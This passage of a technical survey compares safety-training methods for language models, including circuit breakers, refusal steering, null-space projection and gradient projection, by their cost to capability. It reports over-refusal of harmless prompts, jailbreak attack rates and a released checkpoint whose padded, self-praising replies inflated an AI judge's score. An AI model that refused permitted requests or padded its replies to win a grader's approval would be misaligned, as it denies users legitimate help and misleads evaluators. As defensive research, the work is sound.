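| SFT on STAR-1 | 93.1 | 43.5 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 95.8 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 95.1 | 44.2 | 94.2 | 61.7 | 94.2 | 72.5 |
| PPO | 94.6 | 44.1 | 94.5 | 62.1 | 95.8 | 72.2 |
| SAVeR² | 98.4 | 47.4 | 97.8 | 64.8 | 99.5 | 73.8 |

The plain reinforcement learning methods and SFT are about equally safe, so their capability losses can be compared directly. The exception is GRPO at 14B, whose safety score of 94.2 is 1.6 points below those of SFT and PPO. At the two smaller sizes, plain reinforcement learning kept less than 1 point more capability than SFT. At 14B it kept 3.5 to 3.8 points more, though nearly half of GRPO's lead comes from HumanEval. The 7B model still lost almost 4 points with plain GRPO, while the losses in *Retaining by Doing*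 were near zero. Training on fresh replies therefore reduces the capability lost in safety training but doesn't eliminate it.

SAVeR² did better than all three on both measures. It adds several things to GRPO:

- A short round of SFT on 100 examples teaches the model to assess a request before answering, so that early samples contain something to reward.
- A selection step discards the easiest prompts and favours those of moderate difficulty, where rewards within a group are likely to differ.
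- The reward has four parts. The reasoning should identify the danger, neither reasoning nor answer should contain harmful material, the two should agree, and the answer should offer safe help.
- Mathematics, coding and general questions, with their own rewards, run alongside the safety prompts.
- A projection removes the part of the safety update that would harm performance on those questions.

The projection starts from two gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² then replaces g_s with

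g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, if the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 1), so the safety step no longer conflicts with the reasoning gradient. Reasoning is guaranteed this protection only for very small steps and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix. Null-space reinforcement learning also relies on a projection.

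Sun and colleagues describe SAVeR² as effectively eliminating the safety tax. The average scores nearly support that, but results on individual tests are less even. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test with 166 problems, the 7B model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten problems. Without the projection, it scored 32.5%, two problems fewer, and its MATH-500 score was 90.6% instead of 93.1%, so the projection seems to help modestly. The extra mathematics and coding practice may also have taught the model something new, which would hide some of the capability lost in safety training.

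### Refusals of harmless requests

Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the prompts used in training. If every safety prompt is harmful and every refusal is rewarded, a model that refuses anything suspicious gets the maximum reward on those prompts.

In the SAVeR² experiments, the original 7B model refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests. SFT on STAR-1 raised the rate to 35.0%, and SAVeR² raised it to 47.7% when its training included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Sun and colleagues added such prompts and rewarded the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, and the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

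The 7B model's safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version without the lookalikes, so the most impressive results appear to come from a model that refuses almost half of the harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### Distance on harmful and harmless prompts

*RL's Razor* measures divergence on the new task, which in refusal training means harmful requests. Sun and colleagues measured the reverse KL between SAVeR² and its original model token by token, on both safety and general prompts. It stayed high throughout the reply on safety prompts and very low on general ones. The model kept most of its ability despite the large divergence on the task it was learning.

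That does not refute the original finding, since SAVeR² also trains on general questions and *RL's Razor* did not. It does suggest that a large divergence on harmful requests need not reduce capability if something else keeps the model's behavior on ordinary requests from changing much. Divergence on harmless prompts is probably the more useful measure for a developer, but nobody can list every ability worth checking, which is the problem Shenfeld and colleagues set out to avoid.

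Training on fresh replies can also teach the model unwanted changes if the signal that scores them is poor. Fu and colleagues train a model to match a frozen copy of itself that is given a safety instruction, but the instruction changes the copy's style as well as its safety. *EOPSA* examined the small group of tokens on which the two differ most and found that 71% of them had nothing to do with safety. Those tokens accounted for 52% of the group's divergence, so about half of the strongest signal was teaching the model to phrase things differently.

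The copy also became less reliable as replies grew longer. After a long unsafe opening, it was less often able to steer the reply back to safety, and its corrections to later tokens became noise. *EOPSA* therefore limits each reply to a length at which the copy can still steer it back, and raises the limit as the model becomes safer.

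## Changing internal representations

SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning all train a model through the text of its replies, while representation methods work on the activations that produce that text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary refusal training leaves the ability to write harmful text intact, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still use it. The paper's "circuit breakers" disrupt the activations behind the harmful text. In principle this should do little damage to other capabilities, because ordinary text depends on other activations, but the training also needs a second loss that penalizes changes on harmless examples. Much of the preserved capability may come from that penalty.

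### Representation rerouting step by step

The main circuit-breaker technique, representation rerouting, uses two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen, and training adjusts LoRA adapters in the other.

Circuit breaker training also uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, all written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, mainly ordinary conversations and the prompts from XSTest.

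Call the frozen copy's activations at a chosen layer a₀ and the adapted copy's activations a. At step t of T, the training program does the following:

1. It draws examples from both sets and runs them through both copies.
2. On the harmful text, it computes the rerouting loss, L_s = max(0, cos(a₀, a)). The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. On the retain set, it computes the retain loss, L_r = ‖a₀ − a‖, the distance between the two vectors.
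4. It adds the two losses with changing weights, L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T.
5. It adjusts the adapters to lower L.

Suppose a₀ is (3, 4). If a is also (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1. If training turns a to (4, −3), the loss is 0. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), lowers the cosine to −1 but doesn't lower the loss, which can't go below zero. The retain loss is stricter, since it also depends on length. The vector (6, 8) points the same way as (3, 4), so the cosine is still 1, but the distance is 5.

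The two copies start out identical, so the rerouting loss begins at its maximum and there is nothing to repair on the retain set. The loss weights are scheduled to match. With α = 10, the value used for Llama-3, the rerouting weight c_s falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the retain weight c_r rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and gives increasing weight to restoring the ordinary ones.

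Neither loss specifies what the model should say instead of the harmful answer. The model often starts to give that answer and then drifts into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues therefore counted garbled replies as refusals, along with replies containing the usual refusal phrases, when they measured over-refusal.

Llama-3 already refused most plain harmful requests, so those requests did not produce the activations that the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. They also put refusals in the retain set so that training would not damage the model's existing refusal behavior. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

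### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The attack success rate (ASR) in this table is an average over ten conditions, one of them without a jailbreak.

| | Mistral-7B: before | After | Llama-3-8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR, % | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
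| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six other ability tests, % | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| HellaSwag alone, % | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused, % | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Circuit breakers cut the attack success rate by about 90% on both models, though they proved less robust in later tests than this result suggests. Average ability scores hardly changed, but both models lost about two points on HellaSwag, and the Llama model refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before.

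For comparison, the paper includes R2D2, a Mistral model adversarially trained to refuse jailbreak prompts generated during training. R2D2 had an average ASR of 31.7% and scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, against 7.60 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Adversarial training probably lowered R2D2's score by less than this 1.60-point gap, since R2D2 did not start from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The paper's text puts the loss at "over 8%", while a fall from 7.60 to 6.00 would be 21%. R2D2 also scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU (61.3% against 59.1%).

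Zou and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the reply when it detects harmful content. It did nearly as well as rerouting. They trained it on the same two sets of text used for rerouting and set its threshold so that it blocked about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model refused. Over five conditions, the average ASR for Llama-3 was 32.6% without protection, 6.8% with the best probe and 3.1% with rerouting. Because a probe doesn't change the weights, every reply it lets through is exactly what the original model would have written. The probe therefore provided most of the safety gain with no loss of ability beyond the blocked replies, although nobody in these tests tried to fool the probe itself.

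### Ablations

In further runs, Zou and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and averaged the attack success rate over six conditions. The standard version for Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 2.5% and scored 8.0 on MT-Bench.

The choice of data affected both the ASR and the MT-Bench score. Removing the examples that contained only harmful answers raised the ASR to 5.8%, with little change in MT-Bench. Removing refusals from the retain set lowered the ASR to 0.6% but also lowered MT-Bench. Including refusals therefore reduced safety slightly but helped preserve general ability, even though refusals are not examples of ordinary work.

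The choice of rerouting loss also mattered. One variant pushed harmful activations towards a random vector, drawn afresh at each step, instead of turning them away from their original direction. It had the same MT-Bench score as the standard version but a higher ASR, at 9.7%. The loss from RMU, an older method for removing dangerous knowledge, pushes harmful activations towards one fixed random vector. It did not work at all on Llama-3. On Mistral it produced a safer but less capable model than the standard loss, with an ASR of 2.8% against 7.0% and an MT-Bench score of 7.1 against 7.5. With one run each, those two results don't show which loss preserves more capability at equal safety.

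None of these runs removed the retain loss, so they can't show how much of the low cost it explains.

### The image experiment

Zou and colleagues also applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which combines an image encoder with a Mistral language model. They froze the image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, and placed adapters only in layers 14 to 16. Training alternated between text examples and examples with images. To make the harmful image examples, they had a model describe ordinary photographs and an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers based on the descriptions. They also added ordinary questions and answers about images to the retain set.

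The researchers tested the model on 133 harmful requests with images, and then again after altering the images to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they gave the original model a prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning about images, and LLaVA-Wild tests conversation about them.

| | Original | With safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
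| Harmful answers, ordinary images, % | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Harmful answers, altered images, % | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| MMMU | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Circuit breakers did better than the safety prompt on all four measures and kept the ability scores within half a point of the original model's. The prompt lowered the LLaVA-Wild score by 3.3 points, so a safety measure can reduce capability even when it doesn't change the model's weights. The over-refusal test covered only the text models, so it is unknown how often the protected image model would reject a harmless picture.

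### A public checkpoint that scored too well

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran MT-Bench on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues released. It scored 7.20, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 6.44. Safety training rarely improves the score that much, so they looked at the replies.

The released circuit-breaker model's settings specified the wrong end-of-turn token, and in 120 of 160 replies it finished its answer and then invented further turns of the conversation. The judge, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, apparently scored the extra length as thoroughness. On one coding question, the two models wrote identical code, but the original got 5 out of 10 and the circuit-breaker model, which added praise for its own answer, got 9.

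Wertheizer and colleagues then trained their own circuit-breaker model with the correct settings. It ended its responses normally and scored 6.24, which was 0.18 below the baseline in their main comparison. Nearly all of that loss came from role-play questions, where the score fell from 6.30 to 4.80. Scores in the other seven categories changed by at most 0.35 points in either direction. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model reluctant to take on a persona, which would be a change in willingness more than in ability.

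The 2024 loss of 0.05 may therefore be an underestimate, if the same fault lengthened the replies in that test. The multiple-choice results from 2024 are more reliable because longer replies don't raise the score, and they also show only small losses on average.

A more serious problem appeared on OR-Bench, where the retrained Llama model gave garbled replies, such as one word repeated endlessly, to 77% of 1,320 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Its refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 66.0% to 17.4% because the garbled replies contained no refusals, though such a drop would normally count as a large improvement. MT-Bench has few prompts of this kind, so its scores barely reflected the problem.

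The original circuit breakers may not garble replies this way. Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and applied the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20. They were also testing a rival to their own method, and their figures for circuit breakers on Mistral disagree, with 22.1% of replies garbled in one table and 83.1% in another. Still, a method that garbles harmful replies can also garble harmless ones, and a test that only measures refusals won't detect this.

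### The retain loss as an anchor

The retain loss serves the same purpose as the KL anchor in preference optimization, but it compares activations instead of output probabilities. In the Llama-3 runs, the adapters stop at layer 20 and the layers above are frozen, so if the activations leaving layer 20 are unchanged throughout a text, the output is also unchanged and the KL divergence on that text is zero. A nonzero change in activations guarantees little about the KL divergence, and in the toy experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the activation change predicted forgetting poorly.

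The rerouting loss has no term that preserves ordinary ability, just as the SFT loss has no term that preserves skill at algebra. Adapters in 21 layers could lower the rerouting loss by scrambling the activations for all text, harmful or not, and only the retain loss penalizes that.

The best evidence on the importance of such terms comes from AnchorRep's own training method, whose loss has five parts:

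- A repulsion term makes the model's activations on harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, frozen model. (The name AnchorRep refers to this second model, which is something to move away from, so it is the opposite of an anchor in the sense used here.)
- A refusal-direction term pushes those activations towards the ones that go with refusing.
- An activation anchor, much like the retain loss, penalizes changes from the original activations, five times as heavily on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.
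- A KL anchor penalizes changes in the output probabilities on harmless prompts.
- An SFT term trains the model on written refusals.

Wertheizer and colleagues removed one term at a time on Mistral-7B and left the others as they were. These are the changes relative to the original model:

| | MT-Bench, points | Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All five terms | +0.07 | +4.4 |
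| Without repulsion | −0.29 | +32.4 |
| Without refusal direction | −0.62 | +30.4 |
| Without activation anchor | −3.07 | +56.8 |
| Without KL anchor | −5.34 | +77.9 |

All five versions in the table had attack success rates (ASRs) of 1.5% or less, so their capability losses can be compared at nearly equal safety. The two anchors matter far more for capability than the terms that act on harmful prompts. The version without the KL anchor scored about 1 out of 10 on MT-Bench and refused every safe prompt in XSTest, so it had probably learned to refuse everything and may have forgotten very little.

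The exact sizes are less reliable than the ranking. Wertheizer and colleagues had tuned the five weights together, so removing any one without adjusting the rest exaggerates its importance. Even doubling the weight of the activation anchor raised over-refusal by 54.8 points. Two rows of their results are also identical in every column despite using different weights on the refusal-direction term, which looks like a copying error.

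Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, explain differently how a method can preserve capability. Their method builds on the finding that models represent "this request is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two separate directions in the activations, and that some jailbreaks work by weakening one while the other stays strong. HARC trains the model to activate both directions together on harmful text. Chua and colleagues report that this cuts the average attack success rate (ASR) to less than a quarter of its original value on two models without reducing general ability. They attribute the preserved ability to the training involving only two directions out of thousands.

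The LoRA adapters can change directions other than the two that HARC's two-direction loss measures, and that loss does not directly penalize such changes. A KL anchor on harmless prompts does, and Chua and colleagues give it the largest weight of any term because they consider capability the easiest thing to damage.

This kind of anchor works with any training method. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adds a KL penalty on harmless examples to ordinary SFT on refusals, as Lee and colleagues did with some success, and uses no loss on activations. So SFT should be able to provide at least part of the protection that circuit breakers do.

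The choice of representation loss still affects safety. At the same MT-Bench score, Llama-3 was less safe when trained with the random-vector loss than with the standard loss. Methods that work on activations can also reduce capability sharply. CRL, another representation method in the AnchorRep comparison, lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by 2.36 points and left its MMLU score at 25.5%, about the same as guessing.

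To settle the question, someone would have to train one model with the rerouting loss and another with SFT on refusals, use the same retain set and retain loss for both, and compare them at the same ASR. None of these papers includes that comparison. For now, the ablations suggest that the anchors are the main reason circuit breakers reduce capability so little.

### Steering with a refusal direction

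Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The usual method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts that it refuses and a set that it answers, and record the activations at the last token of each prompt at a chosen layer.
2. Average each set and subtract, which gives the refusal direction r = mean(refused) − mean(answered).
3. When the model runs, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αr, where α sets the strength.

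Averaging removes most of what is particular to single prompts and leaves the differences between the two sets. The difference should be refusal, but it can also include others, such as topic. Chua and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding the refusal direction made a model refuse harmless requests, so the direction affects behaviour.

That result also shows the method's main drawback. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along r exceeds 5. A cooking question has a component of 0, a disguised harmful request 2, and a harmless chemistry question 3. With α = 4 (and r of length 1), the components become 4, 6 and 7, so the model now refuses both the harmful request and the chemistry question. No value of α makes it refuse the harmful request without also refusing the chemistry question, because steering adds the same amount to every component and the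 chemistry question's is always larger.

Steering can also damage the replies the model still gives, since the later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that MMLU scores fall as the steering strength α rises, although its example steers models towards "evil" rather than refusal. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites earlier work with losses of 2 to 4% on general tests. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe losses on MMLU, but it tested only one strength, and a weaker setting might have done much less harm.

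The capability loss also depends on how often steering alters text that needed no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a method that adjusts a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. When the method steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, the model's MMLU score fell by 16 points, because the method also adjusted many neutral tokens whose activations lay on the wrong side. The same model kept most of its capability when steered towards compassion.

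### Conditional and null-space steering

Conditional steering adds the refusal direction only when a prompt looks harmful. A typical version compares the prompt's activations with those of known harmful prompts and sets the steering strength α to zero if the similarity is below a threshold. The model is unchanged on prompts below the threshold, so it loses capability only on harmless prompts that trigger the steering by mistake.

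This makes conditional steering only as good as its detector. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared plain and conditional steering on requests for help with crimes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused 84.6% of harmful requests and 25.0% of harmless ones with plain steering. With conditional steering it refused 81.8% and 1.8%, so nearly all the over-refusal disappeared with only a small loss of safety. On Llama-3.2-1B, the model refused 65.4% of harmful requests and 48.6% of harmless ones with both versions, which suggests that the detector treated every prompt as harmful. On Llama-3.2-3B, conditional steering led the model to refuse only 41.2% of harmful requests, compared with 75.2% for plain steering, because the detector missed many of them.

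Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the threshold with linear algebra. They add a vector that depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. Δh should be zero for harmless prompts, so that steering changes nothing, and should equal the refusal direction r for harmful prompts.

To meet the first condition, they collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H and find the directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space of H. They then write Δ = MP, where P is a projection that keeps only the part of an activation in the null space. Since PH = 0, ΔH = 0 for any M. To meet the second condition, they choose M by least squares, so that MPh is as close as possible to r for a sample of harmful prompts.

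In a small example, activations have three components, and the third is zero for every harmless activation. P keeps the third component and sets the others to zero. The harmless activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so steering adds nothing to the original activation at any strength. The harmful activation (2, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), which M can turn into r.

The null space serves the same purpose as the retain set in circuit breakers, but the retain loss only penalizes changes on harmless examples, while the projection prevents them. Sheng and colleagues report that their method resists jailbreaks better than earlier kinds of steering and largely preserves general ability.

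The guarantee covers only activations that are linear combinations of those in the harmless sample. If the sample contains as many linearly independent activations as an activation has dimensions, no direction is at right angles to all of them, and the method must use directions in which harmless activations are merely very small. The protection is then approximate, and a large λ magnifies the remaining error. A harmful request can also escape if its disguise gives it the activation (2, 1, 0), which steering leaves unchanged.

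### Editing a small part of the weights

Steering needs extra code every time the model runs. C-ΔΘ, a method from Kasliwal and colleagues, instead builds the steering into the model by permanently changing a small share of its weights. It works on one category of harm at a time, such as crime or hate.

The first stage looks for the "circuit", the part of the network that matters most for refusal. The program runs the model twice on a harmful prompt, first followed by the opening of a refusal and then by the opening of a compliant answer. For each channel (one output of one layer's feed-forward block), it estimates how much the model's next-token prediction would change if that channel carried its value from the second run instead of the first. The top 15 or 20% of channels form the circuit, which contains less than 5% of the model's weights.

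The second stage trains two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts. One learns to begin with refusals and the other with compliant answers, and in both copies only the weights in the circuit can change. The new weights are

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ the refusing copy and θ⁻ the compliant one. The subtraction cancels any change that both copies have in common, such as an adjustment to the style of the training prompts, and keeps what distinguishes refusing from complying. To choose α, Kasliwal and colleagues tried a range of strengths and took the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts, provided that refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 10% (15% for health and legal advice).

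For requests about crime, the refusal rates in percent were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Harmless | Gemma-3-4B: harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 | 1.2 | 34.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain steering | 84.6 | 25.0 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| Conditional steering | 81.8 | 1.8 | 78.4 | 19.4 |
| Weight edit without the circuit | 86.0 | 15.4 | 83.0 | 3.0 |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6 | 2.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

On Gemma, C-ΔΘ did better than every alternative on both measures. On Llama, it did about as well as conditional steering, which refused slightly fewer harmful and harmless requests. Results were weaker for health and legal advice. The edited Llama model refused only 51.4% of the unacceptable health requests and 10.8% of harmless prompts.

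The capability scores after each edit, in percent, were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| Crime | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 | 54.7 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Hate | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| Health | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 52.6 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| Legal | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 54.2 | 77.0 | 75.2 |
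| Sexual content | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 | 53.5 | 75.7 | 74.9 |

Knowledge scores barely changed, and mathematics scores fell by at most 2.5 points. Llama lost more on IFEval, which tests the ability to follow exact instructions. Its score fell by between 5.0 and 8.5 points after three of the five edits. Those three edits also caused the most over-refusal, so the model may have refused some of the IFEval prompts. However, Gemma refused even more harmless prompts after the legal edit and lost nothing on IFEval. All of these scores come from a single training run per edit.

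A developer would normally want to cover all five categories at once. Kasliwal and colleagues merged the edits for sexual content and health on Gemma, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 6% to 1.6%. They interpret this as merging making the edits more selective. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health, so the merged edit may simply be weaker.

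The evidence that the circuit itself matters is mixed. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the channels that had ranked lowest for refusal. On Llama, the refusal rate for harmful requests was on average 20 points lower than with the real circuit, as it should be if the ranking is meaningful. On Gemma, the difference was less than 4 points. *SafeEvo* (2026), which traced such circuits in Llama-3-8B during safety training, may help explain this. It found that one model can contain several refusal circuits and that they drift as training goes on.

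C-ΔΘ has no retain set or KL anchor, and its second stage uses harmless prompts only to choose α. Its small losses on MMLU and GSM8K therefore show that an explicit anchor isn't the only way to limit capability loss. The protection may come from restricting which weights can change, or from subtracting the two copies. The main results don't show which, because they give capability scores only for the original model and C-ΔΘ, not for the same edit without the circuit.

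## Which parts of the network the update changes

The small losses with C-ΔΘ are consistent with the idea that the safety tax depends on where training changes the network. On this view, learning to refuse reduces capability more when it moves the weights in directions that ordinary skills also depend on. (A direction here is a fixed pattern of changes, such as raising one weight by 2 and lowering another by 1.) Researchers call this overlap gradient interference. The concept comes from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones.

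### When a training step leaves a skill alone

Let L_ref be the loss on some ordinary examples, such as mathematics problems with solutions, and let g_ref be its gradient. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

L_ref(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_ref(θ) + ⟨g_ref, Δθ⟩

The loss stays the same if the dot product is zero, meaning the update is orthogonal (at right angles) to the gradient. To protect several skills, the update has to be orthogonal to each skill's gradient.

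An ordinary safety step is Δθ = −η · g_s, where g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and η is the learning rate. To make the step orthogonal to the capability direction (the line along g_ref), the training program subtracts the component of g_s that lies along that direction, as in SAVeR².

Suppose a model has two weights, a safety gradient of (3, 4), a capability direction of (1, 0) and a reference gradient of (−1, 0), so ordinary skills get worse when the first weight falls. With η = 0.1, the ordinary step is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the safety loss by about 2.5 and raises the reference loss by about 0.3. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 4) and the step to (0, −0.4). The safety loss then falls by about 1.6, and the reference loss stays approximately the same. Protecting the skill therefore reduces the progress on safety in each step by about a third. If the safety gradient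 had been (3, 0), projection would have reduced it to zero and the step would not have changed the weights.

This subtraction gives the same result whichever sign the reference gradient has. If the reference gradient had been (1, 0), the ordinary step would have improved the skill, and projection would have removed that improvement. SAVeR² avoids this by projecting only when the two gradients conflict.

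### OGPSA and its rivals

Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, turned the rule into a training method called OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). It works with any loss, and runs as follows:

1. Compute one gradient on a batch of helpful conversations and another on a batch of truthful answers, drawn from 200 examples of each.
2. Convert the two gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1.
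3. At each training step, subtract the parts of the safety gradient that lie along those two vectors, and update the weights with the rest.
4. Recompute the two vectors every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO, because the gradients change as the weights do.

To a first approximation, this step lowers the safety loss more than any other step of the same size that is orthogonal to the reference gradients.

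Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. They used SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, and combined each with OGPSA or one of three simpler remedies: LoRA, merging and data mixing. Merging averages the trained weights with the original ones. Data mixing added 10,000 ordinary examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers.

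In the next table, safety is the average of four published scores, three for refusing harmful prompts and one for resisting jailbreaks. Ability is the average of six published scores, which cover factual recall, science, general knowledge, instruction following, helpfulness and honesty, and resistance to misleading wording. The table also shows the score for IFEval, the instruction-following test, in a separate column.

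| | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Ability | IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Ability | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 49.3 | 67.3 |
| SFT | 85.4 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 79.8 | 47.0 | 57.1 |
| SFT, merged | 73.6 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.1 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| SFT with data mixing | 68.4 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 65.2 | 46.5 | 58.6 |
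| SFT with OGPSA | 83.1 | 55.7 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 48.7 | 60.3 |
| DPO | 72.6 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| DPO, merged | 63.3 | 56.2 | 62.5 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 74.0 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 59.0 |
| DPO with data mixing | 60.9 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 78.9 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 79.7 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
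| SFT then DPO, merged | 77.6 | 54.5 | 60.4 | 72.7 | 48.2 | 62.1 |
| SFT then DPO with LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| SFT then DPO with data mixing | 73.7 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 69.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 |
| SFT then DPO with OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 57.7 |

On Llama, OGPSA is at least as safe as the plain method in all three settings, so the two methods' capability losses can be compared directly. OGPSA cuts the average loss from 2.3 points to 0.6 with SFT, from 9.0 to 0.1 with DPO, and from 6.3 to 1.4 with both. On Qwen, it beats plain DPO on both safety and capability. In the other two Qwen settings, it scores 0.6 to 2.3 points lower than the plain method on safety but 2 to 3 points higher on capability.

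Merging mostly preserves ability by giving up safety. Data mixing gives up even more safety, and with DPO it left Llama less safe than before training. With SFT, it also failed to preserve ability, perhaps because the added answers came from other models and were themselves unfamiliar text. An SFT run took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with data mixing.

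The paper's summary figure is less informative. It averages the percentage change on all ten tests, and for Qwen after SFT and DPO, OGPSA raises this average from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that rise come from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where the model went from 0.53% correct to 3.03%. The original model scored only 3.33%, so this gain of 2.5 percentage points counts as a 75% change on that test.

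The plain averages also hide some losses. With DPO on Llama, OGPSA raised refusals of the unsafe XSTest prompts from 81.0% to 95.0%, but the StrongREJECT score, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, fell from 97.7 to 85.9. Qwen showed no sign of this weakness. On that model, OGPSA lowered the success rate of an attack that automatically searches for harmful completions from 32% to 26% with SFT and from 54% to 24% with DPO. None of the ten tests measures refusals of harmless prompts, and each row comes from one training run.

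### NSPO

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to reinforcement learning. Its method, NSPO, uses the inputs to each layer instead of gradients to find the directions to avoid.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Before training, Niu and colleagues run ordinary text through the model and store the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

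(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on that text does not change. Such updates are in the null space of the ordinary inputs. AlphaSteer uses the same algebra to adjust activations while the model runs, whereas NSPO uses it to train the weights.

Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose that one row of W has a safety gradient of (3, 4) and that every ordinary input lies along (1, 0). Projection leaves (0, 4), and with η = 0.1 the row changes by (0, −0.4). The output for an ordinary input of (2, 0) does not change, while the output for a harmful input of (2, 1) changes by −0.4. A learning rate a hundred times higher would not change the ordinary output either. OGPSA has no such guarantee, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights.

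If every layer that training changes meets the condition, each one passes the same activations to the next as before, so the model's final output on the stored text doesn't change. As with AlphaSteer, the protection is only approximate in practice, because NSPO also treats a direction as free if the inputs have only a very small component along it. The threshold is 0.0005 on the eigenvalues of KKᵀ.

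NSPO adds this projection to GRPO and drops GRPO's KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues criticize for pulling the model back towards a less safe reference model. The projection instead limits how much the model's outputs change on ordinary text, but not on harmful requests.

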